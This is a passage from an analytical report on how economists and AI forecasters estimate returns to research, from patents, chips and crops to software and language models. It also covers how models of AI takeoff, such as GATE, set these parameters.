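Early evidence for diminishing returns came from patents. Economists noticed in the 1980s and 1990s that the number of patents per researcher had been falling in the United States and other countries, and some of the models that followed Romer's were designed to explain this. Regressions on individual companies also suggested diminishing returns. In 1984 Hausman and colleagues estimated, using data on 128 American companies between 1968 and 1974, that a 10% increase in research spending went with about 4.8% more patents at the start of the period and 3.4% more at the end.

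Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, repeat this work with much better data. They match American patents to confidential Census Bureau records of nearly all private employers outside farming, from 1977 onwards. Their totals show the same pattern that Bloom and colleagues found, with research spending up roughly threefold and growth in sales per worker roughly flat. But they object to the inference that ideas are getting harder to find. Dividing growth by research effort assumes that ideas turn into growth at a fixed rate, so anything else that slows growth, such as regulation or weaker competition, looks like a shortage of ideas.

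Fort and colleagues therefore study the two steps separately, first from research to patents and then from patents to growth. Patents per dollar of research, adjusted for consumer prices, rose to about 1.5 times their initial level by the 2010s. Among listed companies alone, the ratio fell. The Compustat results may therefore not hold for all companies, especially as listed companies' share of American patents dropped from 63% to 55% over the period. Adjusting for consumer prices rather than wages makes the evidence for Fort and colleagues' conclusion look weaker. Wages rose faster than prices, so research spending divided by wages would have grown more slowly, and patents per effective researcher would have risen to more than 1.5 times their initial level.

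Counting patents treats trivial and major ones alike, so the study also measures how often other companies cite the patents and how many are "breakthroughs", meaning their wording is much closer to that of later patents than earlier ones. Citations and breakthroughs per research dollar were both higher at the end of the period than at the start, even among listed companies, although breakthroughs surged with personal computers and the internet and then fell back.

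The regression estimates moved in the opposite direction to the 1984 result. A company that raised its research spending by 10% received about 2.5% more patents in the late 1970s and about 4.6% more by the 2010s. Fort and colleagues don't claim these estimates are causal, since something else might raise both a company's spending and its patents. They argue that such a bias would have to grow over time to produce the increase.

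Their third test is whether the average company patents less than it used to, after accounting for changes in its research inputs. They run it in 18 versions, with different measures of patents and research, and find a steady, statistically significant decline in only two. One of the two uses the most familiar combination, patents granted against research spending, and there patents grew much more slowly than research spending predicted. Overall, the evidence from this test is more mixed than the paper's title suggests.

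To link patents to growth, Fort and colleagues compare each company's patent growth with its growth in sales per worker. The two are positively correlated in most periods, most strongly in the most recent years. After 2002, factors common to all companies lowered growth, regardless of a company's own patents. One possible reason, they suggest, is that companies now gain less from each other's ideas.

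#### What the rise in patents implies for β

A rise in patents per dollar is compatible with a positive β. Fort and colleagues divide the number of new inventions by research effort, while Bloom and colleagues divide the percentage growth rate by it. In Romer's model, where β is 0, inventions per researcher rise in proportion to the stock of existing inventions. In Jones's version, they still rise if β is below 1, but more slowly. A 1.5-fold increase therefore counts against a β above 1, but it doesn't show that β is 0.

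The paper's figures allow a rough estimate of β and r. Research spending rose 2.9-fold and patents per dollar 1.5-fold, so the yearly number of patents rose a little over fourfold. If the stock of inventions grew by about the same factor, Romer's model predicts that patents per dollar should also have risen more than fourfold. The 1.5-fold rise implies a β of about 0.7 and an r of about 1.4, assuming steady growth, a λ of 1 and that a patent represents the same amount of invention throughout. Under these assumptions, ideas became harder to find in Bloom and colleagues' sense, but much less so than the national totals suggest.

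Fort and colleagues also object that β can fit any history if economists let it differ between industries and periods. Bloom and colleagues have an answer for the differences between industries, since some products may be easier to improve than others. A β that changes over time is harder to defend, because the model treats β as a fixed property of the technology.

#### What the dispute changes

Both groups accept that a dollar of research is now associated with less growth than in the 1970s, but they disagree about whether the decline happens in research or afterwards. In the Asterisk essay *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find*, Tadepalli takes the second view and suggests that ideas "might just be harder to sell".

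This dispute doesn't affect r for a technology measured in its own units, such as transistors per chip. Researchers can compare the growth of chip density with the growth of chip research without knowing what a transistor adds to national income, and the same is true of software efficiency in AI.

It does affect what more research would do for the economy. The Economic Innovation Group's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, from the institute where Goldschlag works, applies this point to AI. If lower gains per researcher are the main constraint, a large supply of AI researchers would be enough to speed up growth. If the constraint lies between invention and growth, those researchers could produce many more inventions with a smaller effect on output. In that case, r for AI software could still be above 1, but it would be a poor guide to what happens to the economy.

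### Research that defends a market

Companies can also use research to keep rivals out, for instance by patenting variations of their own product so that nobody else can sell something similar. Bloom and colleagues themselves note that a shift by established companies towards such defensive research would lower research productivity even if ideas were no scarcer. They cite a 2007 growth model in which this happens, but they don't test this explanation.

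Fort and colleagues exclude a company's citations of its own patents from their citation counts, because these may reflect attempts to block competitors. The remaining citations per research dollar rose for most of the period and levelled off in the last decade. That is hard to reconcile with patenting having become mainly defensive, though it doesn't account for defensive spending that never leads to a patent. Defensive spending is less of a problem for the crop studies, since part of the research was public and public laboratories have no market to protect.

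Defensive research would change r for a single technology only if its share of research spending changed, because r depends on growth rates. Suppose chip companies had spent a tenth of their research budgets on defensive research in 1971 and half in 2014. Total research effort rose 18-fold over that period, so research that improves chips would have risen only 10-fold, and r would be about a quarter higher.

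Bloom and colleagues mention another possible cause. Publicly funded research has shrunk as a share of the American economy, so companies may have had fewer basic discoveries to build on. Studies that count only company spending leave out this research, which grew more slowly than company spending. Including it would lower the growth of total effort and raise r, by an amount that depends on how much each technology relies on basic science.

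## From falling research productivity to a returns figure

The results so far are yearly rates of decline in research productivity. These rates can't be used directly in takeoff models, because r also depends on how much progress the research produced. At the end of their 2017 paper, Bloom and colleagues divide each field's rate of decline by the growth rate of its technology, which gives the difficulty exponent β.

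With λ set to 1, the idea production function makes research productivity proportional to A to the power −β, so research productivity falls by about β per cent whenever A grows by 1%. Dividing the rate at which research productivity falls by the growth rate of A therefore gives β. In the economy as a whole, research productivity fell by 5.1% a year while technology grew by about 1.5%, so β is 3.4. For chips, β is 6.8% divided by 35%, or about 0.2. With λ at 1, r is 1/β.

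| Field | β | r = 1/β | r as growth of technology divided by growth of effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip density | 0.2 | 5 | 5 |
| US economy | 3.4 | 0.29 | 0.35 |
| Corn, narrow count | 7.2 | 0.14 | 0.18 |
| Corn, broad count | 4.5 | 0.22 | 0.33 |
| Soybeans, narrow | 6.3 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| Soybeans, broad | 3.8 | 0.26 | 0.23 |
| Cotton, narrow | 2.5 | 0.40 | 0.23 |
| Cotton, broad | −0.9 | none | about 1 |
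| Wheat, narrow | 6.8 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Wheat, broad | 3.7 | 0.27 | 0.53 |
| Listed companies, sales | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.5 |
| Listed companies, stock-market value | 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.8 |
| Listed companies, employment | 1.8 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Listed companies, sales per worker | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.7 |

*The β column is Bloom and colleagues' own. The other two columns are arithmetic on their figures. Companies are those followed for three decades.*

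Later presentations of the work are consistent with the main values. Bloom and colleagues' March 2018 slides give 3.4 for the economy, 0.2 for chips, 4.8 for seeds as a group and 1.1 for listed companies. Bui Duc Thinh's 2025 slides on their 2020 article repeat the two divisions above, with the same results of 3.4 and 0.2. The economy's β is sensitive to its small denominator. If technology had grown by 1.7% a year instead of 1.5%, β would be 3.0, but r would still be about 0.3.

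The last two columns would match if every field had been on a steady-growth path, but most were not. Corn yields grew by about 1.4% a year on average while narrow research effort grew by 7.8%, which gives an r of 0.18. But corn's yield growth also slowed over the period. In 1/β, that slowdown counts as further evidence that ideas were getting harder to find, so the figure is lower. Cotton's yield growth sped up, so its 1/β is higher than the ratio on the narrow count, and its β is negative on the broad count. A negative β would mean that a fixed number of cotton researchers could produce accelerating growth forever, which is implausible, and it probably reflects a poor starting decade.

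For listed companies, whether the estimated returns are above or below 1 depends on the method. Three of the four values of 1/β are below 1, while all four ratios are above it. 1/β is the better guide if the companies' growth slowed because their ideas ran out, and the ratio is better if it slowed because young companies mature and their markets fill up. Company accounts can't distinguish between these explanations, so this row is weak evidence on whether returns are above or below 1.

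The figure for the economy has a different weakness, because it may include growth that didn't come from research. Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, writes long-run growth as the growth rate of research effort multiplied by the degree of increasing returns, which corresponds to r here. He also argues that for more than fifty years American growth ran well above its long-run rate, partly because workers and capital moved to better uses. Counting the gains from those moves makes r too high. If they supplied a fifth of the 1.5%, the ratio of growth rates would fall from 0.35 to 0.28.

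### Moore's law worked through

Chips are the only field with an r far above 1. Chip density doubled every two years from 1971 to 2014, which makes 21.5 doublings. Research effort rose 18-fold over the same period, or about 4.2 doublings. Dividing 21.5 by 4.2 gives an r of about 5.1, so each doubling of research effort came with about five doublings of density.

The figure of 21.5 doublings is based on an assumed constant growth rate of 35%. Guzey and colleagues put the number at about 20. They calculate that chips were gaining transistors 1,155,546 times faster in 2014 than in 1971. If growth is exponential, the number of transistors rises by the same factor, which is 20.1 doublings and lowers r to 4.8.

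Uncertainty about effort matters more. Industry-wide effort rose 8-fold (3 doublings) by the lowest count, which gives an r of about 7.2, and 26-fold (4.7 doublings) by the highest, which gives about 4.6. Even counting only Intel's effort, which mostly reflects one company's growth from a tiny start, gives about 2.5. Every accounting choice that Bloom and colleagues tried leaves r well above 1.

The critics' corrections raise r further because they reduce the rise in effort without changing the measured progress. Guzey and colleagues halve the narrow count to remove research for other uses, which leaves a 4-fold rise in effort and an r above 10. Anyone who thinks Bloom and colleagues overstated the difficulty of chip research should therefore expect returns above 5.

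If the count missed research that contributed to denser chips, and that research grew faster than the research counted, r would be lower. Missing research can't plausibly bring r down to 1, though, because total effort would have had to double 21.5 times, a rise of about three million-fold.

### Why the mildest diminishing returns came with a steep decline

Research productivity fell faster in chips than in the overall economy, and chips have the smallest positive β in the table. Bloom and colleagues call this puzzling at first sight and ask why companies invest so much in a sector where research productivity falls so sharply.

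Research productivity falls at a rate equal to β times the technology's growth rate. Chips have a low β and fast growth, so the decline is 0.2 times 35%, or about 7%. The economy has a high β and slow growth, so the decline is 3.4 times 1.5%, or about 5%. Chips grow 23 times as fast as the economy, but their research productivity falls only 1.3 times as fast, which accounts for the 17-fold difference in β.

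Growth on that scale required a rapid expansion of research. If chip companies had expanded their research by 4.3% a year, the rate for the economy, instead of 6.8%, then with the same β, density would have grown by about 22% a year and doubled roughly every three years. Research productivity would have fallen by only 4.3% a year, more slowly than in the economy as a whole, and chips would have looked like an easier field even though β was unchanged.

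Bloom and colleagues suggest that chip companies kept expanding their research because so many industries use computers that demand for better chips grew fast enough to make the extra research worth paying for. This is plausible, but they don't test it. They also say that research grew faster in semiconductors than in any other part of the economy. Their own crop figures contradict this, since narrow seed research grew by 7.8% a year for corn and 7.9% for soybeans, but their explanation doesn't depend on it. Corn research grew faster than chip research, yet corn yields grew by only 1.4% a year, against 35% for chip density, so β is more than thirty times higher for corn than for chips.

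Other technologies may resemble chips. In the 2018 slides, Bloom and colleagues list cases they considered but dropped because they couldn't measure the research behind them, including solar panel efficiency, the price of genome sequencing, the price of light and the speed of aircraft. The table therefore covers fields with good records of research spending, and one high value among so few fields doesn't show how rare high values are.

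### What λ changes

The conversion above set λ to 1, but the ratio of growth rates doesn't need that assumption. Two explanations fit the chip record equally well, and λ/β is 5 in both. In the first, researchers never duplicate each other's work, so λ is 1 and β is 0.2. In the second, they duplicate a lot, so λ is 0.5. Effort that doubled 4.2 times then had the effect of only 2.1 doublings, and density could have kept up its pace only if ideas got harder to find half as quickly, with β at 0.1. Bloom and colleagues similarly say in their slides that research has to double every so many years to keep growth constant, whatever λ is.

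λ matters a little when growth changes over the period. Using λ = 3/4 for the economy reduces the fall in research productivity by a quarter of the 4.3% yearly growth in effort, or about 1.1 points. That gives a β of about 2.7 and an r of about 0.28, close to the 0.29 in the table.

The two explanations imply very different short-run growth if research effort jumps. Suppose chip research had grown tenfold overnight. With λ at 1, the growth rate of density also rises tenfold, and density increases about 14-fold in the first year. With λ at 0.5, the growth rate rises only 3.2-fold, and density increases about 3-fold. Density eventually gains about 17 extra doublings in either case, because r is the same, but it gains them much more slowly with λ at 0.5.

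λ itself may also be lower after a jump, because Bloom and colleagues expect more duplication when a field expands quickly. Every r in the table comes from decades of gradual expansion, so none covers the rapid rise in effort that would occur if AI systems took over research quickly. A lower λ with the same β means a lower r, so the historical ratio could overstate returns in the years that matter most for a takeoff.

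### How the unit of output changes r

Two researchers could agree on every fact about chips and still report different values of r, because r depends on how they measure progress. Transistor density counts transistors per unit of area, but one could as reasonably count transistors along a line, which gives the square root of density. When density doubles, the linear count rises by a factor of only 1.4, so it grew by 17.5% a year while density grew by 35%. For the same research effort, r is about 2.5 with the linear count and 5 with density.

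Replacing A with A to the power k multiplies r and every growth rate of the technology by k, and divides the difficulty exponent by k. Both values of r are correct, but interpreting either one requires knowing its unit.

Some proposed changes of unit go beyond geometry. In a book published by the OECD, Kressel agrees that doubling the number of transistors has become harder but disputes that this number is the right measure of progress, since much research goes into energy efficiency and other qualities of a chip. The 2020 article by Bloom and colleagues also measures chips by the total factor productivity of the semiconductor industry. On that measure, research productivity still fell by between 3.2% and 6.1% a year from 1975 to 2011, depending on which spending they counted. To calculate r, the industry's productivity growth, instead of 35%, is divided by the rate of decline. If that growth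 were 20% a year, a decline of 5.6% would imply an r of about 3.6.

Another assumption, about what a single idea adds, affects research productivity but not r. Guzey and colleagues point out that nobody knows whether a chip idea adds a fixed percentage of transistors or a fixed number. If each idea adds a fixed percentage, research productivity fell 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. If each adds a fixed number, it rose 64,197-fold. This supports their conclusion that the case study depends on the assumed form of an idea, but only for research productivity. r is calculated from the growth of the transistor count and the growth of effort, which are the same under either assumption. A 64,197-fold rise in transistors gained per researcher, alongside a 1.16 million-fold rise in the count, implies the same r of 4.8.

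The objection applies fully to the title of the 2017 paper, and Bloom and colleagues partly concede it when they remark that the title could have asked whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. In a short blog post, *Should-Read*, the economist Brad DeLong (2017) asks why exponential growth should be the benchmark at all. He accepts that progress is getting harder in what he calls their "level-log specification", and finds it unsurprising that innovations add less to well-being as people get richer. He ends by saying he needs to think about it more.

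Bloom and colleagues are right that a test of growth models like Romer's has to use percentages, because those models make predictions about percentage growth. But this doesn't show that percentages matter to anyone else, since a farmer might care about bushels and a patient about years of life.

### Why medicine has no β

Bloom and colleagues leave the β column of their table blank for new drugs, cancer and heart disease, because β describes percentage growth and they measured medical progress in absolute amounts. They explain in a note to the table that the units would matter for health technologies.

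The problem is more serious in medicine than in chips, where there are a few natural units and each one grows exponentially. American life expectancy rises by about 1.8 years per decade, which is 0.24% a year for a life of 75 years. But a doctor might measure progress against one disease by the fall in its death rate. If that rate drops by 2% a year, technology grows by 2% a year on that measure. If research effort grew by 4% a year, r would be 0.06 on the first measure and 0.5 on the second.

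Life expectancy also grows linearly, so its percentage growth rate slowly declines and there is no steady-growth path from which to calculate a ratio. A β based on life expectancy would depend on the years chosen as well as the unit.

### The unit that the AI question needs

In AI, the feedback loop determines the unit for A, because the threshold at r = 1 applies only if A measures how much research labour a fixed stock of chips can supply.

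Other units are usable if the threshold changes with them. Suppose that a fixed stock of chips supplies research effort in proportion to A to the power k:

$$E = cA^{k}$$

Substituting this into the idea production function makes the growth rate of A proportional to A to the power λk − β. Growth then accelerates when λk is larger than β, or

$$r > \frac{1}{k}$$

When software is measured by the computing needed to train a model, each doubling might make only 1.4 times as many AI researchers available. In that case, k is 0.5 and r has to exceed 2. If each doubling makes four times as many available, k is 2 and an r of 0.6 is enough. Interpreting a measured r for AI software therefore requires an estimate of k.

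Under the same rule, the values in the table can't simply be compared with 1. Corn's r of 0.14 is based on yield in bushels per acre, and a higher yield doesn't proportionally increase the supply of corn breeders. Chip density has an r of 5, but whether that is enough for chips to drive their own improvement depends on how much additional research a doubling of density would provide. If it doubled the supply of researchers, r would be five times the threshold. If it raised the supply by only 10%, k would be about 0.14, the threshold would be about 7, and an r of 5 would fall short. Whether the chip figure is informative about software at all is a separate question, which depends on how similar the two kinds of research are.

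## Returns measured in software itself

Software research is much closer to AI research than corn breeding or chip manufacture is, so an r measured on software applies more directly to AI. In 2024, Erdil and colleagues estimated r for five kinds of software: a chess program, computer vision, reinforcement learning and two families of mathematical problem-solvers. Their central estimates run from about 0.8 to 3.5, above the US economy's 0.3 and below the 5 for chips. All are above 1 except the estimate for chess, which has by far the best data.

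### Fitting the equation

Most of the figures for chips and crops came from dividing one growth rate by another. Erdil and colleagues use that division only as a check, and where they have enough data they fit the idea production function itself. The function has three unknowns (θ, β and λ), so it takes at least four measurements of the technology's level to pin them down, and more if the data are noisy. They start from the equation's exact solution, which links the technology's level at two dates:

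$$A(t_2)^{\beta} - A(t_1)^{\beta} = \beta\theta \int_{t_1}^{t_2} E(t)^{\lambda}\,dt$$

The right-hand side adds up the research effort between the two dates, adjusted for duplicated work. The left-hand side is the progress this effort produced, on a scale where equal amounts of adjusted effort always produce equal progress. For any guess at the three unknowns, the equation predicts the later level from the earlier one.

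Software improves unevenly, so Erdil and colleagues add random variation to the equation and, for chess, allow for occasional large jumps. They then use maximum likelihood, which finds the values that make the recorded history most probable, and rerun the fit 100 times on artificial versions of the data to see how much the estimates vary.

### Chess

Stockfish is an open-source chess program and one of the strongest in the world. Its developers rate new versions in Elo, the system used for human players. They have also measured how much better the program plays when it has more time to compute. Erdil and colleagues use that relationship to convert Elo gains into gains in software efficiency. By their formula, a new version that plays about 99 Elo points better on the same hardware counts as a doubling of efficiency.

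The measure of research effort is the number of tests completed each day on Fishtest, the platform where the project tries out proposed changes. The data cover about a decade, with daily figures for effort and 255 observations of efficiency.

The fit gives a λ of 0.39 and a β of 0.48. Doubling the number of tests speeds up progress by only about 31%, and each doubling of efficiency slows progress by about 28%. The returns to research are 0.825, with a standard error of 0.15. If the errors follow a bell curve, there is roughly a one in eight chance that the true value is above 1.

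With r this close to 1, progress would slow only gradually. If AI systems running on a fixed stock of chips did all the research, and the chess values applied to them, each doubling of efficiency would take about 6% longer than the one before. After a thousandfold improvement, a doubling would still take less than twice as long as at the start.

#### Does effort matter at all?

Erdil and colleagues also check whether the number of tests helps to explain progress. They compare their model with one in which λ is 0, so that Stockfish improves at a pace unrelated to testing. A standard statistical test favours their model (p = 0.004). They then fit both models to the first 80% of the data and use them to predict the rest. The later data are about 16 times as probable under their model, an advantage they describe as only slight.

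The estimate for the US economy is even less certain. When Erdil and colleagues apply the same method to the data that Bloom and colleagues collected, r comes out at about 0.25, but they can't reject a λ of 0. Research effort and productivity both rose so smoothly that their correlation is 0.974, and 67 years of data are only about as useful for separating λ from β as three independent observations would be. Erdil and colleagues conclude that these data alone can't justify the belief that more researchers drove American growth. In chess, tests and efficiency moved much less closely together, so the two exponents can be estimated separately.

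#### Why dividing the growth rates overstates returns

Stockfish's efficiency grew by 55% a year and the number of tests by 23% a year. Dividing the first rate by the second gives an r of 2.4, almost three times the fitted value.

Dividing efficiency growth by the growth in tests gives the right r when growth is steady, but Stockfish's was not. With an r of 0.825, tests growing by 23% a year can sustain efficiency growth of only about 19% a year. In the fitted equation, Stockfish grew faster than that because it was a young project with easy improvements still available, and its growth would gradually fall towards 19%. With simple division, all of the 55% efficiency growth is attributed to the growth in testing.

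Suppose a new project runs 1,000 tests a day for ten years. It still improves, quickly at first because so little work was done before. Its effort has not grown, so dividing its rate of improvement by its growth in effort gives infinite returns. The error lasts longer when λ is low, because growth in testing then adds little to the speed of progress and the project takes many years to settle onto its steady path.

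#### Progress may attract effort

The fit assumes that testing causes progress, but progress may also affect how much developers test. Stockfish's efficiency jumped in 2020, when it began to evaluate positions with a small neural network. If the jump drew in developers who then ran more tests, the fit would count the jump as a result of those tests, and λ would come out too high. If developers instead work harder when progress stalls, λ could come out too low.

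Economists call this problem endogeneity, meaning that the supposed cause depends partly on the effect. The usual remedy is to find a factor that affects progress only by changing effort, such as a rise in electricity prices that leads people to switch off the computers running the tests. Erdil and colleagues looked for such a factor but found nothing suitable. They say that better controls could overturn even their finding that effort matters in chess.

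The count of Fishtest tests also leaves out work done elsewhere, including the neural network research that made the 2020 jump possible. Erdil and colleagues note that one could count only the people working on leading chess programs or everyone in the world who works on game-playing software, and that in a young field the narrow count can grow far faster than the broad one. A slower-growing count would give a higher r.

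### Four fields with one growth rate each

The other four fields have no such record. For each of them, Erdil and colleagues have one average rate of improvement, taken from earlier studies.

In computer vision, where software learns to recognise images, efficiency means how little computing it takes to train a model to a given accuracy. In reinforcement learning, it means how little practice the software needs to reach a given score. A program could learn from less practice but do more computing on each attempt, so the reinforcement learning measure is less relevant to an AI workforce.

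A SAT solver takes a logical formula whose variables can each be true or false. It looks for values that make the formula true, or proves that there are none. Engineers use these solvers to check chip designs. Linear programming finds the best way to use limited resources when every cost and limit is proportional to the quantities involved. It can find, for example, the cheapest mix of animal feeds that supplies enough protein. In both cases, efficiency means how quickly a program solves a given problem on the same computer.

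Erdil and colleagues measure research effort by counting the people who published papers on each subject in OpenAlex, a database of research publications. For computer vision, they count only people who published papers that also concern deep learning.

| Field | Period | Efficiency doubles every | Growth of efficiency per year | Growth of authors per year | Ratio of the two | Fitted r (median) | 90% interval |
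|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 2012–2022 | 9 months | 92% | 64% | 1.45 | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning | 2015–2019 | 11 months | 76% | 46% | 1.66 | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 |
| SAT solvers | 1997–2018 | 2 years | 35% | 8% | 4.17 | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 |
| Linear programming | 1998–2018 | 6.3 years | 11% | 7% | 1.51 | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 |

*Growth rates are arithmetic on the published doubling times and ratios, with continuous compounding as for chips.*

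The highest estimate rests on the weakest measurement. The two-year doubling time for SAT solvers comes from a one-sentence claim in the summary of a 2020 study that better algorithms had contributed at least as much as better hardware. Erdil and colleagues combined this claim with the two-year doubling of Moore's law. They add that progress on some SAT problems has been much faster and on others much slower. Epoch AI, where they did the work, says in its summary that none of the four medians is significantly above 1. The interval for SAT solvers excludes 1, but it doesn't include the uncertainty in the doubling time.

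#### How one number can produce an interval

One growth rate can't determine three unknowns, so Erdil and colleagues use Bayesian inference. They start with a broad range of plausible values, called a prior, and narrow it by favoring values that would have made the observed growth likely. Their prior for r has a median of 1 and a 90% interval from 0.03 to 37.5. Updating on a single growth rate narrows this to the intervals in the table.

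Some of that narrowing comes from the prior, not the data. Erdil and colleagues set it up so that efficiency and effort typically grow together at steady rates, as they do in many fields. As expected, the fitted medians are close to the ratios of the growth rates, particularly for vision and reinforcement learning. They say this part of the prior has a large effect on the results, and that there is too little data to test whether the model fits.

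A single average growth rate can give a misleading estimate. If the Stockfish chess data had also consisted of only one, the same approach would probably have given an answer much closer to 2.4 than to 0.83. An error of the same size in vision would put its r at about 0.5, but the error there is probably smaller, because vision's author count grew by 64% a year and fast growth in effort brings a field onto its steady path sooner. The number of authors grew slowly in SAT solvers and linear programming, but both fields were already mature when the data begin. The size of the error can't be determined without a full data series for each field.

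The separate estimates of λ are even less informative. The medians for the four fields run from 1.26 to 2.14, all implausibly above 1, but the interval for vision runs from 0.29 to 6.02. Chan and colleagues use a λ of 1.40 in their worked example, which is an average of estimates of this type. In chess, the only field with enough data to estimate λ directly, the estimate is 0.39.

#### Authors as a measure of effort

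An author count gives the same weight to someone who publishes one short paper as to someone who works on the subject all year. It may also include people who use a technique without improving it, such as a transport planner who solves a scheduling problem with linear programming. It misses engineers who make commercial solvers faster but publish nothing. These errors cancel if the mix of people stays the same. If a field becomes fashionable and draws in many occasional authors, the count grows faster than real effort, and the estimate of r is too low.

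Erdil and colleagues also leave computing out of their effort counts for these fields. Computer vision researchers had far more computing for experiments in 2022 than in 2012. If the extra computing contributed to progress, total research effort grew faster than the number of authors, and the returns to total effort are lower than the figures in the table.

### A wider set of estimates, and adjustments to them

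*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) collects estimates for six areas, ranging from 0.8 to about 4. Five come from Erdil and colleagues, so the agreement between the two works adds little evidence. The sixth, for algorithms in general, is the highest.

Eth and Davidson start from a study of many families of algorithms over several decades, in which the median family became 28% more efficient each year on large problems. They estimate effort from American data for 1970 to 2014, when programming jobs grew about 12-fold and computer science degrees about 20- to 25-fold, or roughly 7% a year. By these estimates, efficiency grew about four times as fast as effort.

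Both numbers in the division are doubtful. Nearly half the algorithm families barely improved, so the median is close to a large group with returns of about zero, and a slightly different selection of algorithms could have changed it a lot. Most programmers write applications, so growth in their number is a poor guide to how many people were trying to find faster algorithms. Eth and Davidson themselves call the assumptions questionable.

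#### Two measurements of vision

Eth and Davidson also report older OpenAI measurements of image-recognition models, which show slower progress than the figure Erdil and colleagues used. Between 2012 and 2019, the computing needed to train a model to a fixed standard fell 44-fold, so efficiency doubled every 16 months instead of every nine. Between 2012 and 2017, the computing needed to run such a model fell 18-fold, a doubling about every 15 months.

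If the number of authors also grew by 64% a year in the periods OpenAI measured, dividing the growth rates gives an r of about 0.8 for training and 0.9 for running, instead of 1.45. These two figures are rough because OpenAI's periods are shorter and the number of authors may have grown at a different rate during them. Still, switching between two published measurements of progress in the same field is enough to move r from above 1 to below 1. The 90% interval for vision doesn't include this uncertainty because it takes the nine-month doubling time as given.

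#### Gains that efficiency measures miss

Eth and Davidson think the published figures understate progress in AI software. Developers improve a finished model with further training on specific tasks and with supporting software that lets it use tools or check its work. These gains multiply the gains in training efficiency, and they suggest this could as much as double r. New abilities, as opposed to cheaper versions of old ones, might raise r by a similar factor. With both adjustments, their best guess for r is about 1 to 4, which they lower to about 0.5 to 2 for the case where the stock of chips stops growing.

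The adjustments are judgements rather than measurements. They are reasonable for output, since AI models plainly became more useful in ways that training efficiency doesn't capture. But people also worked on those improvements, and if their number grew faster than the number of authors already counted, the estimate of effort has to rise too. The factors of two are therefore probably closer to upper limits than to central estimates.

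### Language models

Language models matter most for this question because current AI systems that do research are built on them. In 2025, Anson Ho, who co-wrote the 2024 study, and Parker Whitfill extended its method to language models. Tadepalli lists their results as 1.89 for language models, with an interval of 1.07 to 3.21, and 1.26 for computer vision, with an interval of 0.73 to 2.09. The vision figure is lower than the previous year's 1.44 but well inside that estimate's interval.

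Ho and Whitfill measured effort by counting papers about both language processing and deep learning. This leaves out ideas from other fields. For example, the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, uses residual connections, a technique that draws on work in computer vision. The count also leaves out what companies learn but never publish, and the computing used for experiments. Like the earlier estimates, their estimate relies on one average rate of progress.

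Ho and Whitfill tried a second measure, based on OpenAI's growth between 2022 and 2025. The company's staff grew by about 85% a year and its computing by about 130%. They give computing two thirds of the weight, roughly its share of OpenAI's research spending, so total effort grew by about 115% a year. They estimate that training efficiency grew by about 110% a year. Dividing efficiency growth by effort growth gives an r just below 1.

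| Measure of efficiency | Measure of effort | r |
|---|---|---|
| Computing needed for training | Papers on language processing and deep learning | 1.89 |
| Computing needed for training | OpenAI staff | 1.3 |
| Computing needed for training | OpenAI staff and computing | 0.96 |
| Mainly computing needed to run a model | Staff at leading AI companies | 1.07 |

*The second and third values are arithmetic on Ho and Whitfill's growth rates. The last is Tadepalli's 2026 estimate, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52.*

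The first three rows use nearly the same rate of progress, so most of the difference between them comes from how they count research effort. The number of papers grew more slowly than OpenAI did, so counting papers makes each doubling of effort look more productive. Neither count is complete. OpenAI uses ideas from universities and other companies, where research has probably grown more slowly. Including that research would lower the measured growth of effort and raise r, but nobody has a good record of how much computing academic researchers used.

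As with Intel in the chip study, the growth of one young company overstates the growth of effort in its whole field.

#### AI's own contribution

Staff counts also now leave out some research effort, because AI systems do part of the work of producing their successors. Chan and colleagues report that at Anthropic the share of approved code written by AI systems rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026.

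If AI tools had raised the output of each member of OpenAI's staff by 30% a year, effort would have grown by about 111% a year instead of 85%, and the staff-only estimate would fall from 1.3 to about 1. This adjustment matters little for estimates from data that end in 2022 or earlier, but it affects any estimate that includes 2025 or 2026. The gap grows as AI does more of the work, so a later estimate based on staff numbers could show rising returns when only the uncounted share of effort had risen.

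Cunningham and colleagues consider the link from AI capability to research effort the hardest part of the feedback loop to measure, because an AI system that writes most of the code doesn't necessarily do most of the research. They suggest that AI companies publish how much computing they use to run models, by type of work and over time. Chan and colleagues want companies to report how they divide research spending among staff, experiments and AI systems that do research. They argue that governments should consider making such reports compulsory, since much of the data exists only inside the companies.

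## How AI takeoff models set the figure, and what depends on it

A takeoff model needs a value or range of values of r for software, and estimates from software research run from about 0.8 to 4. Some modellers use a published estimate unchanged, and others adjust one by judgement. Two calibrations from 2026 calculate a new ratio from recent growth at AI companies. None of these models takes its software returns from data on chips, crops, medicine or the wider economy.

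### Hardware and software in the compute-centric models

Tom Davidson's 2023 report for the funder Open Philanthropy, *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, covers research on chips as well as software, so it also needs a returns figure for hardware. Davidson put that figure at about 5.2, with a range from 4.3 to 7.1.

This is almost the same as the 5 for chip density, but it comes from different data. According to *GATE*, which borrows the number, Davidson estimated it from 2006–2022 data on graphics processors, the chips that train most AI models, rather than from Bloom and colleagues' transistor counts. *GATE* applies Davidson's figure to computations per dollar, which is closer to what AI developers care about than transistor density is. The agreement is some evidence that chip research has high returns, but it isn't evidence about software research.

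For software, *GATE* uses an r of 1.25, which it describes as roughly the returns that Erdil and colleagues found across several fields. It also needs separate values for λ and β, so it takes λ = 0.4 from the chess estimate and divides by 1.25 to get a β of 0.32. This combines a λ from one field with an r based on several. The chess data alone gave an r of 0.83 and a β of 0.48.

The documentation gives λ as 0.4 when research effort is measured in researchers and 0.14 when it is measured in dollars. *GATE* assumes that 10% more spending buys about 3.5% more research labour, so it multiplies 0.4 by 0.35 to get the second figure. The list of software parameters gives a third default, 0.0625, which looks like a misprint. That number is the low end of the range given elsewhere, and *GATE*'s calculated constant for software research, 0.0307, is correct only if λ is 0.14.

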